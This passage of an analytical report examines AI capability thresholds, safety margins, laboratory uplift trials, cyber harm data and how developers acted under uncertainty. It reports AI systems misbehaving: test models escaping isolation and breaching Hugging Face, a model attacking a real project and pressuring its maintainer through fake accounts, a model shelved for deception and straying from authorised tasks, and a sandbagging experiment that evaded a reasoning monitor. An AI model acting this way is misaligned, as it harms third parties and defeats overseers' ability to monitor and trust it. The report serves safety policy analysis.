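Safeguards therefore start at a score of 45. The model scored 52 after training, so it needs them before release. Without a margin, it would still have had no safeguards when users raised its score to 63, although its true ability could then have been 73. The third item on the Code's list is hard to convert into points on a test, so a developer would do better to allow for it by adding a second, independent safeguard.

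A larger margin also causes more false alarms, meaning safeguards on models that would not have crossed the threshold. Caputo and colleagues note that safeguards are often costly and limit how people can use AI, but they don't estimate how many would be unnecessary. Imagine 60 models, 12 at each of the scores 45, 50, 55, 60 and 65. For each model, the understatement is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10 points, and growth anything from 0 to 15, independently of each other. A model that scores 55 crosses the threshold if the two add up to at least 15, and the chance of that is

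(25 − 15)² ÷ (2 × 10 × 15) = 1/3

On average, 4 of the 12 models at that score will cross before the next test. The same reasoning gives 0, 1, 8 and 11 at scores of 45, 50, 60 and 65, for a total of 24 of the 60 models.

| Safeguards start at | Margin | Models that cross without safeguards | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 0 | 24 | 0 |
| 65 | 5 | 13 | 1 |
| 60 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 55 | 15 | 1 | 13 |
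| 50 | 20 | 0 | 24 |
| 45 | 25 | 0 | 36 |

The first few points of margin add few false alarms for each model they protect, and later points add many. Moving the start from 55 to 50 protects one more model but adds 11 false alarms, which is worthwhile only if a missed crossing is at least 11 times as bad as a false alarm. This supports the memo's view that margins should grow at higher tiers. However, nobody can calculate that ratio for a harm whose severity can't be estimated.

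The last 5 points produce 12 more false alarms and, under these assumptions, protect no additional models. They help only if the developer has misjudged the error or the growth, which is a real possibility because the Cybench forecast for 2025 was 20 points too low. The error and the growth are unlikely to be independent, since a single new technique can both reveal hidden ability and speed up growth. If they were independent margins of error, they could be combined as √(10² + 15²) ≈ 18, and safeguards would start at 52.

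Developers can also shrink the margin by improving the evidence. If growth is steady, testing every three months instead of six would halve the expected growth between tests to 7.5 points, so safeguards could start at 52.5. Better elicitation would reduce the error, which developers can estimate by retesting older models with current tools and seeing how much their scores rise.

### Ruling a capability out, or showing that it is present

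One success is enough to show that a model has an ability, if the task was realistic and the model did not cheat, so testers should give it the best possible chance to succeed. According to *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026), a few closely supervised runs suit this purpose, and people can step in when the model meets an obstacle unrelated to the ability, such as a website's check for robots. Testers need large samples only to measure average performance. They also have to make sure the task represents the ability they care about. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a model that scores 90% on a programming benchmark may still be unable to build working software.

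Ruling an ability out takes much more evidence, because testers have to exclude every other explanation for failure. They need strong elicitation, a version of the model that doesn't refuse, training on the task in case the model is sandbagging, and enough different tasks to catch uneven ability. They also need many attempts. If a model fails 100 independent attempts, testers can be 95% confident only that its chance of success is below about 3%, since

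(1 − 0.03)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

An attacker who made 100 attempts with a 3% chance each time would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. If a model fails all ten attempts in a test, its chance of success on each attempt could still be as high as 26%. Testers would need to make far more attempts than any attacker, which is rarely practical for tasks that take hours. They can more easily rule out an ability when the model fails at something much simpler that the ability requires.

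*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* concludes that current tests are not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability. The Code offers an easier route, which is to compare the new model with a reference model. A signatory may treat the new model as "similarly safe or safer" if it foresees no materially different scenarios for harm, the new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks apart from negligible differences, and nothing else about the new model is likely to raise the risk materially. This saves work on minor updates, but any mistake about the reference model carries over to the new one. A model that was on the market before the Code was published can also serve as a reference without having gone through the Code's full assessment, as long as the signatory knows it well and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

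Under METR's template, the developer bears the burden of proof for one tier of biological and chemical risk. A model counts as having reached that tier if it scores about as well on indirect tests as three earlier models whose developers had taken precautions. It leaves the tier only if better evidence, such as a laboratory study with human participants, shows that it doesn't belong there.

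## Do capability thresholds track real-world harm?

A capability threshold tracks harm if systems above it, left unrestrained, would add more harm than systems below it. METR's template allows the results of a laboratory study to override a model's scores on indirect tests, which makes sense only if the two can differ. By late 2026, researchers had evidence from biology, cybersecurity and persuasion on how much they differ. Cyberattacks are common enough to count. In biology, researchers measure whether AI helps people with laboratory work, and in persuasion they measure changes of opinion, so the results in these two fields don't measure harm directly.

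### Biology: high test scores, weak laboratory results

By mid-2025, the leading AI model had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on a test of hard questions about troubleshooting laboratory work, as Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) note in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. They tested whether novices could use this ability. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written questions over two months, with AI for some tasks and only the internet for others. Another 47 people, who could program, did computer-based tasks with either AI or only the internet. Participants had 13 hours for the longest tasks.

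Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Those with AI also outscored experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert results, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models alone often did better than novices using them.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory trial of the same generation of models. The trial randomly assigned 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, to work with either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants had 39 four-hour sessions for five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to use,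 and the assessors did not know which group a sample came from.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three central tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the group without AI. People with AI also tended to get further through the tasks.

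A statistical model that pooled the tasks estimated that AI made people 1.32 times as likely to complete the central sequence (95% interval 0.69 to 2.35). From a starting rate of 6.6%, that would give a success rate of about 8.7%, with a plausible range of 4.6% to 15.5%. For a typical single task, the estimate was 1.42 times, with an upper limit of 2.62, just below the lower limit from the written tests. The difference between the two studies is large, though the comparison is loose because one measured accuracy and the other measured completed work.

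Part of the explanation is that laboratory work needs manual skills that are hard to learn from text. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Novices also struggle to recognise a wrong answer. In one task, people with AI submitted their requests for materials sooner but were no more likely to request the right ones, because the models often recommended the wrong ones.

Anthropic had already placed Claude Opus 4, one of the models in the trial, in its AI Safety Level 3, a tier with stricter safeguards against chemical and biological misuse. According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic based that rating partly on its own trials, in which novices with AI had done notably better at tasks related to acquiring a biological weapon. Hong and colleagues used the models without the safety classifiers that block dangerous requests, so those classifiers cannot explain the weak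 result.

The rating may therefore have been a false alarm, at least for novices, but the trial was too small to show it. So few people finished the central tasks that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%, using the normal 5% standard for statistical significance, each group would need about

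2.8² × (0.066 × 0.934 + 0.132 × 0.868) ÷ 0.066² ≈ 317 people

which is more than four times as many as it had.

The design also limits what the result means. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. But participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never showed a model a picture of their work. Trained biologists, who can spot bad advice, might gain much more than novices. OpenAI and Anthropic also each released a stronger model than those tested before the trial ended, and the paper appeared six months later.

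Anthropic's models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that their risk is low, but passing does not show that the risk is high. Anthropic (2026) calls this a "zone of ambiguity". The company supported an extensive laboratory trial, which it doesn't name, to get better evidence, but found the results ambiguous too. The study by Hong and colleagues fits the description and came out six days before Anthropic's statement, although the funders it mentions are the Frontier Model Forum and Sentinel Bio.

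### Cybersecurity: more attacks, but not from the most capable systems alone

Scores on hacking tests rose steeply in 2026, and models completed for the first time the simulated attack on which Anterola and colleagues based their threshold. On 1 December, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a significant step up in cyber capability" after two models solved the hardest hacking test built by the UK government's AI Security Institute, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*.

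Harm rose as well, but the records differ on how much. The fullest records count software flaws. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *100.000 CVEs* that by mid-November 2026, more than twice as many flaws had been recorded that year as in all of 2025, mainly because people were using AI to search for them. The security company VulnCheck found that the share attackers exploited stayed at about 1.4%. That would mean about 670 exploited flaws among those recorded in 2025 and about 1,370 among those recorded in 2026.

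Other counts show slower growth. *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026) compares new flaws with additions to the US government's list of exploited ones. *Google* (Greig, 2026) gives figures from Google's threat researchers, and *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) gives VulnCheck's figures for the first half of the year.

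| Measure | Change | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws recorded | 48,150 in all of 2025, 97,664 in 2026 by 14 November | Cornelißen |
| Additions to the US list of exploited flaws | Up 37% in a year | Hinton |
| Exploited flaws in Google's count | 127 in all of 2025, 141 in January to August 2026 | Greig |
| Flaws exploited within 31 days of publication | Steady, at roughly 200 in the first half of 2026 | Poireault |
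| Median time from publication to VulnCheck's list of exploited flaws | 120 days in 2025, 80 days in the first half of 2026 | Poireault |

Google's figures show a two-thirds rise in the monthly rate. Depending on the count, exploitation rose by between zero and about 100% while the number of recorded flaws doubled. The 1.4% is also likely to grow, because attackers have had little time to use flaws published in the autumn. Zero Day Clock, a website that tracks exploitation, does not divide one count by the other. More organisations can now register flaws, so part of the growth in the total is unrelated to how many exist.

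A more serious problem is that exploited flaws are a poor measure of harm. Attackers might use one flaw against a single firm or against ten thousand. Many break-ins need no recorded flaw, only a system that somebody left unsecured. The autumn's attacks were largely of this kind. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes a post of 24 November in which the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were combining automated tools, originally written to test defences, with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. None of the weaknesses they exploited was new, and good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks the agency had seen.

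*UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that, three weeks earlier, experts had not yet seen exploitation increase in line with the discovery of flaws. Both statements can be true, since a forgotten access key does not appear in any list of software flaws. Reports of actual breaches measure harm more directly. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (November 2026). The daily rate was more than seven times that of the spring. AI is suspected in many of these cases, but nobody has established how many it caused.

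Some of this harm evidently came from systems below the top tier. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes freely available models as extremely useful for several kinds of hacking. It cites an evaluation in which the Chinese model Kimi 2.5 was competitive with the best American models on structured hacking tasks but worse at finding and exploiting flaws. The share of harm that came from lower-tier systems is unknown, because a reseller may offer access to any commercial model, including the strongest.

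Weaker systems can do this much damage because a threshold usually concerns the hardest task a model can complete, while the autumn's attackers benefited from doing easy tasks quickly and cheaply. Suppose a criminal working by hand tries 20 firms a month and breaks into one, a success rate of 5%. An automated tool that tries 1,000 firms a month with a success rate of 2% breaks into 20, which is 20 times as many despite the lower rate.

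Defenders gain from AI too, and specialists disagree about who gains more. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck argued in July that the leading models were more likely to help defenders, and Poireault reports that attackers had exploited only 14 of 1,061 flaws found with AI. David Chismon of the NCSC expects attackers to benefit more in the short term, because automated defences are not yet reliable. Garrity's figures track what happened to flaws that researchers had found and reported. They are little guide to criminals who use AI to look for old mistakes, so they don't contradict Chismon's forecast.

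### Persuasion: the result depends on the test

Hackenburg and colleagues found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026) that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Judged on persuasive ability alone, such a system would belong in a high tier.

An experiment with 3,160 people suggests that a chatbot's ability to persuade does not carry over to every use (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, November 2026). A single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued its case moved opinion on an economic policy by 21 percentage points. Another chatbot covertly argued against users' views whenever the policy came up, and after eight weeks it had moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 point.

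A developer that tested only open conversation would therefore measure an effect 21 times as large as that of the covert campaign. In the invented manipulation tiers described earlier, 21 points is above the upper cut-off of 15, and 1 point is below the lower cut-off of 5. The same technology could land in the highest or the lowest range depending on which experiment the developer chose, even before considering how many people a campaign would reach.

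The experiment does not show that covert persuasion is harmless. It covered only one policy, and the chatbot argued only when the subject arose, so some users may have seen few of its arguments. A small effect can also matter at scale. One percentage point of 10 million users is 100,000 people, enough to decide a close vote if they voted in line with their opinions. Open persuasion may be the greater danger. People who gave real money to a good cause after talking to an AI might also give money to a fraudster, who would not need eight weeks to persuade them.

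### Harm that depends on propensity

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into parts of the live infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The breach involved tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI told Fortune (2026) and others that it had not intended any of the models involved for public release.

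In one respect, this incident is evidence in favour of hacking tests. The laboratory trial found a wide gap between what models know about biology and what novices can do with that knowledge. The gap is much narrower in cybersecurity, because the model can do the work itself, on the same kind of computers that the tests imitate. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reports that Anthropic later found evidence that its own models had also breached real systems during evaluations.

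The tier's safeguards were the weak point because OpenAI's 2025 policy requires safeguards during development only at the Critical level. Even a correct High rating would have left an internal test without the protections required for release. Axios describes the model behind the breach as separate from Astra, a forthcoming system that OpenAI thought might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* concludes that the guardrails in its public products would have flagged the incident as unsafe. OpenAI has since begun introducing safeguards earlier in development and rewriting the policy.

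In the same month, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during a hacking test run by the AI Security Institute, and used fake accounts to put pressure on the project's maintainer. The institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards and given it internet access, so a higher tier would have made no difference. The institute reported no resulting harm in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). When it replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, the model attacked just as often. When asked separately about such an attack, the model often said it would be harmful.

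Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays. If they are at least as good at hacking as Mythos 5, a capability-based scheme would still place them in the same tier or a higher one. The improvement may be smaller than it looks, because the newer models also wrote more often that they were being tested.

OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of the model's propensities. The model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which examine how a model behaves rather than how able it is. It had shown more deception and more trouble keeping to its authorised tasks, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). OpenAI has no High or Critical level for either problem, so neither would have moved the model up a tier.

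### False alarms, misses and late warnings

The mismatches between thresholds and harm differ in what went wrong, and so in how a developer could correct them.

| Mismatch | Meaning | Likely cases |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm | A system crosses the threshold but would add little harm even without safeguards | Mid-2025 models that helped novices on written biology tests but hardly at all in the laboratory; a chatbot that persuades in open conversation, if the feared harm is covert influence |
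| Miss | The danger comes from a system below the threshold, or from behaviour that the threshold does not cover | Cheap open models in the attacks of autumn 2026; Mythos 5's attack on a real project; deception by GPT-6.1 Astra |
| Late warning | The evidence or the safeguards arrive after the system could already do harm | The Hugging Face breach; laboratory trials that report on models already overtaken |

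The biology case is the least certain of these because the trial could not rule out a doubling of novices' success. The institute's test and the Astra tests revealed dangerous behaviour, but no harm was reported. They therefore show what kind of behaviour a capability threshold can miss, but not how much harm this has caused.

Defenders of company thresholds could also object to counting the autumn's attacks as a miss, because OpenAI's policy is meant for catastrophes and its Critical level was not designed to catch a wave of ordinary break-ins. That is a fair reading of the policy. But Anterola and colleagues expected most of the damage from public access to Mythos-level hacking to come from many small crimes, and a threshold based only on single catastrophes can leave out their combined harm.

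Moving the threshold would not correct all of these errors. A lower threshold would catch more of the cheap models, but it would also impose safeguards on many harmless systems and do nothing about an open model that people have already downloaded. A higher one would reduce false alarms in biology, but it would cause more misses if newer models help novices more than those of 2025 did. Neither change would detect a model that deceives its users. To detect one, a developer needs propensity tests that carry their own consequences, such as the alignment standard that kept GPT-6.1 Astra from release. Where warnings come late, developers need to start safeguards earlier, during internal testing if the model can act on outside computers.

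### Did safeguards prevent the harm?

A high-tier system may have done little damage because the threshold was right and the safeguards worked. Judging thresholds only by the harm that followed would therefore count against the ones that worked.

The reply can't explain the laboratory trial, because the models in it had no safety classifiers. Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of their participants had little difficulty getting sensitive biological information from the models despite the safeguards then in place. The reply is more plausible in cybersecurity. Criminals may have used cheap open models and resold accounts because companies blocked their access to better ones. They may equally have found the cheap models good enough, in which case the safeguards on stronger models made little difference, and the attacks would look much the same either way.

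For biological attacks, waiting for more evidence of this kind is hopeless. Righetti put the yearly chance of a deliberate epidemic at 0.15% without AI and about 1% with it. Two years without such an epidemic would be 99.7% likely in the first case and 98% likely in the second, so a quiet period hardly favours either figure. Even at 1% a year, observers would have to wait

ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 ≈ 298 years

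for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

A laboratory trial with three groups could separate the explanations much sooner. One group would work without AI, another with a safeguarded model, and a third with the same model without safeguards. If only the third group did better than the group without AI, both the threshold and the safeguards would be justified. If both AI groups did better, the safeguards would have failed. If neither did, the threshold would appear to be a false alarm for novices. At the sample size calculated above, the trial would need about 950 people. Researchers would also have to run it quickly, or the models would again be out of use by the time the results were reported.

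Open models offer a natural experiment. Once an open model matches the test scores of one that a company has restricted, people can use that level of ability without the company's safeguards. If the restricted model was dangerous and the safeguards were working, the predicted harm should start to rise at about that time. Researchers would have to allow for changes in defences. The method fails for harms as rare as epidemics, but cybercrime is frequent enough for it to work.

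Companies could also publish how many serious attempts they block and, where investigators can find out, what the users behind them did next. A blocked attempt is evidence that the safeguard prevented harm if the attacker then gives up, but not if they succeed the next day with another model. A company can't distinguish these cases using only its own records. Mishcon de Reya, a law firm, makes this point about Anthropic's misuse report, which covers only Anthropic's own models and so probably understates what the most capable attackers do. Companies would need to pool their records and match them to known incidents.

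Investigators would need to record which model an attacker used, whether its safeguards were on, how the attacker got access and what the damage was. With those four facts for a large sample of incidents, researchers could work out how much harm comes from each tier. Victims often can't identify the model. Hugging Face knew that an autonomous AI system had broken in, but didn't know which model was behind it until OpenAI came forward.

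## What do developers do when they cannot tell whether a threshold has been crossed?

A developer has to choose safeguards for a new model even when tests leave its tier in doubt. Anthropic faced this problem with biological weapons in 2025, and OpenAI faced it with hacking in 2026. Both companies tightened their safeguards before they had shown that a model had crossed the threshold. OpenAI settled the question in less than a month, while Anthropic still had no answer after nine months.

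### Anthropic and biological weapons

Anthropic's threshold concerned people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. A model crossed it if it could significantly help them to make or obtain a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon and use it. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company bore the burden of proof. To keep a model under ordinary safeguards, staff had to show that it was unlikely to reach the threshold, even allowing for the improvements that outsiders would probably make to it. That meant:

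- mapping the likeliest and most serious routes to harm
- testing the model for the skills those routes require
- showing that researchers with realistic resources could not draw those skills out
- forecasting how far results might improve before the next full round of tests

If staff could not make this case, Anthropic would act as though the model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic acknowledged in the policy that it might do this for a substantial period with models that could not be shown to be close to the threshold.

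In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with AI Safety Level 3 safeguards and said it had not yet determined whether the model required them. It did rule out a need for the next level up. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had not needed the Level 3 safeguards, but the company started work on them because it expected that coming models might. Anthropic presented its use of the safeguards for Opus 4 as voluntary caution, although its policy required the same step for any model that it could not show to be far enough below the threshold.

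To limit misuse, Anthropic used safety classifiers to block a small class of information about these weapons. It wanted to prevent long, step-by-step assistance and universal jailbreaks, which are all-purpose tricks for unlocking such assistance. It did not try to block single facts that anyone can look up. To protect the weights, it introduced more than 100 security controls, including a rule that two people must authorise access and a limit on how fast data can leave the computers that hold them. Because the weights are a very large file, the limit gives staff time to notice a theft.

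The classifiers needed moderately more computation and sometimes blocked legitimate questions, but Anthropic later judged the burden on its operations reasonable. It also kept the option of removing the safeguards if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

In February 2026 Anthropic was still in its "zone of ambiguity", where quick tests could not establish whether the biological risk was low or high. A laboratory trial measures the danger more directly, but researchers have to recruit participants, give them weeks in the lab and analyse the results. Developers release stronger models in the meantime, so if a trial takes nine months and a company releases a model every three, the results describe a model that is three generations old.

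If a trial finds that a model helps novices a great deal, its more capable successors very probably can too, so the finding still supports safeguards after the model has been superseded, whereas a finding of little benefit leaves open that the successors provide more. Slow studies can therefore justify adding safeguards but rarely removing them. For example, the laboratory trial of mid-2025 models found no significant benefit from AI, but it could not have shown that the models on sale when it was published were below the threshold.

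### Why precaution persuades few others

When a model reached a threshold, Anthropic planned to apply its own safeguards and use the evidence to persuade other developers and governments to act as well. But in 2026 the company conceded that its uncertainty about whether a threshold had been crossed made for "a weak external case".

A company that pays for its own safeguards only has to convince itself that they are needed. If it wants a competitor to adopt them too, or a government to require them, it has to answer the objection that nobody has shown the danger exists. Failure to prove a model safe may also result as much from the tests as from the model. A competitor that runs different or fewer tests may therefore have no doubts to act on.

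Some other companies followed the precautionary example and introduced similar classifiers for biological weapons. Anthropic also blamed a political climate that favoured competitiveness and growth over safety, which clearer evidence might not have overcome.

### OpenAI and Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, a model it was developing, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives two ways for a model to reach that level:

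- It finds unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, and builds working attacks on them (called zero-day exploits), without human intervention.
- It devises new strategies for attacking well-defended targets and carries them out from start to finish, given only a broad goal.

OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of tests and expert assessments. It reported significant advances in programming and hacking but published no scores, so outsiders could not judge how close Astra was to the threshold. It had rated the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower, at High.

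OpenAI requires safeguards for Critical models during development as well as before release, so the possible rating led it to immediately pause all internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. These controls included isolated test environments, limited access to networks and tools, and stronger encryption of the weights. The company set up automated monitors to read the model's written reasoning during training and testing, and to alert security staff to dangerous actions. It also promised to have government agencies and safety organisations test the model.

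This was less than the full halt that OpenAI had promised in its 2025 policy for Critical models until it had a safeguard standard for them. OpenAI could reply that it had not yet found Astra to be Critical, or that the new controls supplied that standard. Anthropic had less room for such arguments because it had stated in advance, in its own policy, what it would do when it was unsure.

The effects of the decision are hard to separate from those of the Hugging Face breach a few weeks earlier. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company stopped some of its most advanced training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks after the breach. It delayed a large reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts, until 28 August. Axios reported in mid-August that a significant number of research workloads involving Astra and hacking were also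 on hold.

The new monitoring uses about one-fifth as much computation as the work it monitors, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). If staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm, OpenAI halts the process that caused it. As in the Astra decision, but on a smaller scale, work stops unless someone can show that it is safe.

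### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra did meet the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. One piece of evidence was a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test based on 41 known flaws in V8, which runs JavaScript in Chrome. The score may be inflated, because Astra could have learned about these flaws in training. In one task it failed to exploit the flaw it was given, recalled a different one and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 flaws made public more recently. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two previously unknown flaws.

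The best evidence came from laboratory attacks on real software. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra broke through a widely used browser's defences in 29 hours. OpenAI's specialists supervised the attacks for safety but were not allowed to give Astra any ideas. When the specialists discovered that the copy of the browser it had attacked lacked some of the usual protections, they had Astra adapt its attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. In a separate test, Astra went from an ordinary user account to full control of a well-defended operating system within 12 hours.

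Results from Irregular, an outside company that tests AI's hacking abilities, were more mixed. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra never broke into a target with all its defences in place, and both models failed all seven of the hardest challenges. The first of OpenAI's two conditions requires success against "many" hardened systems, but OpenAI gives detailed results for only one browser and one operating system. Even OpenAI's firmer conclusion therefore depended on judging what counts as many and as hardened. The evidence is still far stronger than anything available in biology, because a working attack on current software proves that the ability exists.

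OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after first announcing it. It judged the safeguards sufficient and at first planned to limit access for advanced security work to a small group of testers. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests designed to trick models into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI warned that the extra checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including that of defenders. After shelving GPT-6.1 Astra because of its behaviour, the company released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November and also rated it Critical for cybersecurity, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

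OpenAI could resolve its doubts quickly because testers can let a model attack real software and see within hours or days whether it succeeds. They cannot let novices build a biological weapon to find out whether AI helps them. Precautionary safeguards may therefore be needed only briefly in cybersecurity but for years in biology.

### Three decision rules

A developer can add safeguards when tests show that a model has crossed a threshold, when tests cannot rule it out, or when the probability that it has crossed exceeds a set figure. An invented example shows how much the choice matters when tests are poor. Of 100 models, 30 have crossed a threshold. A poor test flags 90% of those 30 models and 60% of the other 70, which makes 27 + 42 = 69 flagged models. The chance that a model has crossed is then

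27 ÷ 69 ≈ 39% if the test flags it, and 3 ÷ 31 ≈ 10% if it does not

If "shown" means at least 95% certain and "ruled out" means a chance of 5% or less, this test can neither show nor rule out anything.

| Rule | Who has to make the case | Dangerous models without safeguards | Harmless models with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act when the capability is shown | Whoever wants safeguards, such as a safety team or regulator | 30 | 0 |
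| Act unless it is ruled out | Whoever wants to do without them, usually the developer | 0 | 70 |
| Act at a probability of 20% or more | Whoever makes the estimate | 3 | 42 |

If a test flagged 99% of dangerous models and 1% of harmless ones, a flagged model would have about a 98% chance of being dangerous and an unflagged one about a 0.4% chance. All three rules would then lead to the same decisions, so the choice of rule matters more when tests are less accurate.

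The rules also create different incentives. A developer that acts only on proof of a capability saves money if its tests are weak, whereas one that has to rule the capability out has a reason to improve weak tests, because they leave it paying for unnecessary safeguards. But the second developer could also save money by lowering its standard for ruling a capability out, and companies set that standard themselves. For instance, OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra need not count as Critical in biology because it did not reach the cut-off on any of the four relevant tests. OpenAI calls these cut-offs indicative and based three of them partly on a survey of 14 experts.

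Scoring methods can also shift the burden of proof. Models with safety training refuse some test questions, and testers have to decide how to count the refusals. GPT-6 Astra correctly answered 38 of 60 questions about practical laboratory knowledge (63%), which is below the 80% that OpenAI uses as a sign of High ability. OpenAI also counts refusals and deliberately incomplete answers as correct, and the model gave 16 of these, which raised its score to 90%. If the model knew the answers to those 16 questions as often as it did for the other 44, its score would be 38 ÷ 44 ≈ 86%. That is still above 80%, so OpenAI's cautious method probably gave the right result, whereas counting the 16 as wrong would have put the model below the threshold.

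Astra passed the cut-off on three of the four tests for High ability in biology. OpenAI rated it High as a precaution and said that laboratory studies might change the rating. This puts OpenAI in much the same position as Anthropic.

A probability rule allows a developer to weigh the two kinds of error against each other. If *C* is the cost of unnecessary safeguards and *L* is the loss from leaving a dangerous model without them, acting is worthwhile when the probability is above

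*C* ÷ (*C* + *L*)

If missing a danger is 11 times as bad as adding unnecessary safeguards, the developer should act when the probability that the threshold has been crossed is above 1 ÷ 12, or about 8%. Waiting for 95% certainty makes sense only if unnecessary safeguards are at least 19 times as bad as a missed danger, which is hard to believe when the danger is a weapon that could kill thousands of people.

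The drawback is that a poor test barely changes the estimate, so the result depends heavily on what the estimator believed beforehand. The example began with a 30% chance that any given model had crossed the threshold. A developer that began with 10% would put the chance for a flagged model at only 14%, and would do nothing under the 20% rule. Anthropic's requirement that a crossing be "unlikely" resembles a probability rule, but the company never said what probability counts as unlikely. Stating one would make such decisions easier to check, provided independent experts supplied the starting estimate.

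For severe harms, the best of the three rules is to act unless the capability has been ruled out, as long as safeguards impose as little burden as Anthropic's classifiers. A probability rule becomes more attractive when the response is more burdensome, such as a long pause in training. The probability rule is least useful for harms whose severity nobody can estimate, because *L* is then unknown.

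### Will "cannot rule out" cover every new model?

If developers must add safeguards whenever they cannot rule out a capability, and their tests keep falling behind new models, every new model could end up in the same tier. The tiers would then no longer separate models that need special safeguards from those that don't.

Models' growing ability to hide what they can do makes this worry more serious. In one experiment, OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions the model deliberately got wrong, compared with nearly all of them for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch such behaviour reliably. The model was following instructions, so the experiment does not show that it underperforms of its own accord, but a developer that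 took that possibility seriously enough could never trust a low score.

So far, the tiers still separate models. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the stronger safeguards and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 without them. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's latest ratings, which also differ between the company's two November models.

| Model | Cybersecurity | Biology and chemistry | AI self-improvement |
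|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Critical | High | Below High |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (November 2026) | Critical | High | Below High |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | Critical | High | High |

However, only the last column separates these models. In cybersecurity this isn't a failure of the rule, because OpenAI concluded that all three meet the Critical threshold and so belong in the same tier. But OpenAI has no level above Critical, so its scheme can't distinguish a model that barely qualifies from one that is far more dangerous.

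The objection is stronger in biology, where doubt alone can put a model in the High tier. The next tier, Critical, can still distinguish between models there only if developers can rule it out. Mowshowitz, who writes regularly about new models, doubted that the GPT-6.2 models were Critical in biology but could not confidently rule it out. A developer that was equally unsure and applied the rule strictly would have to classify both models as Critical.

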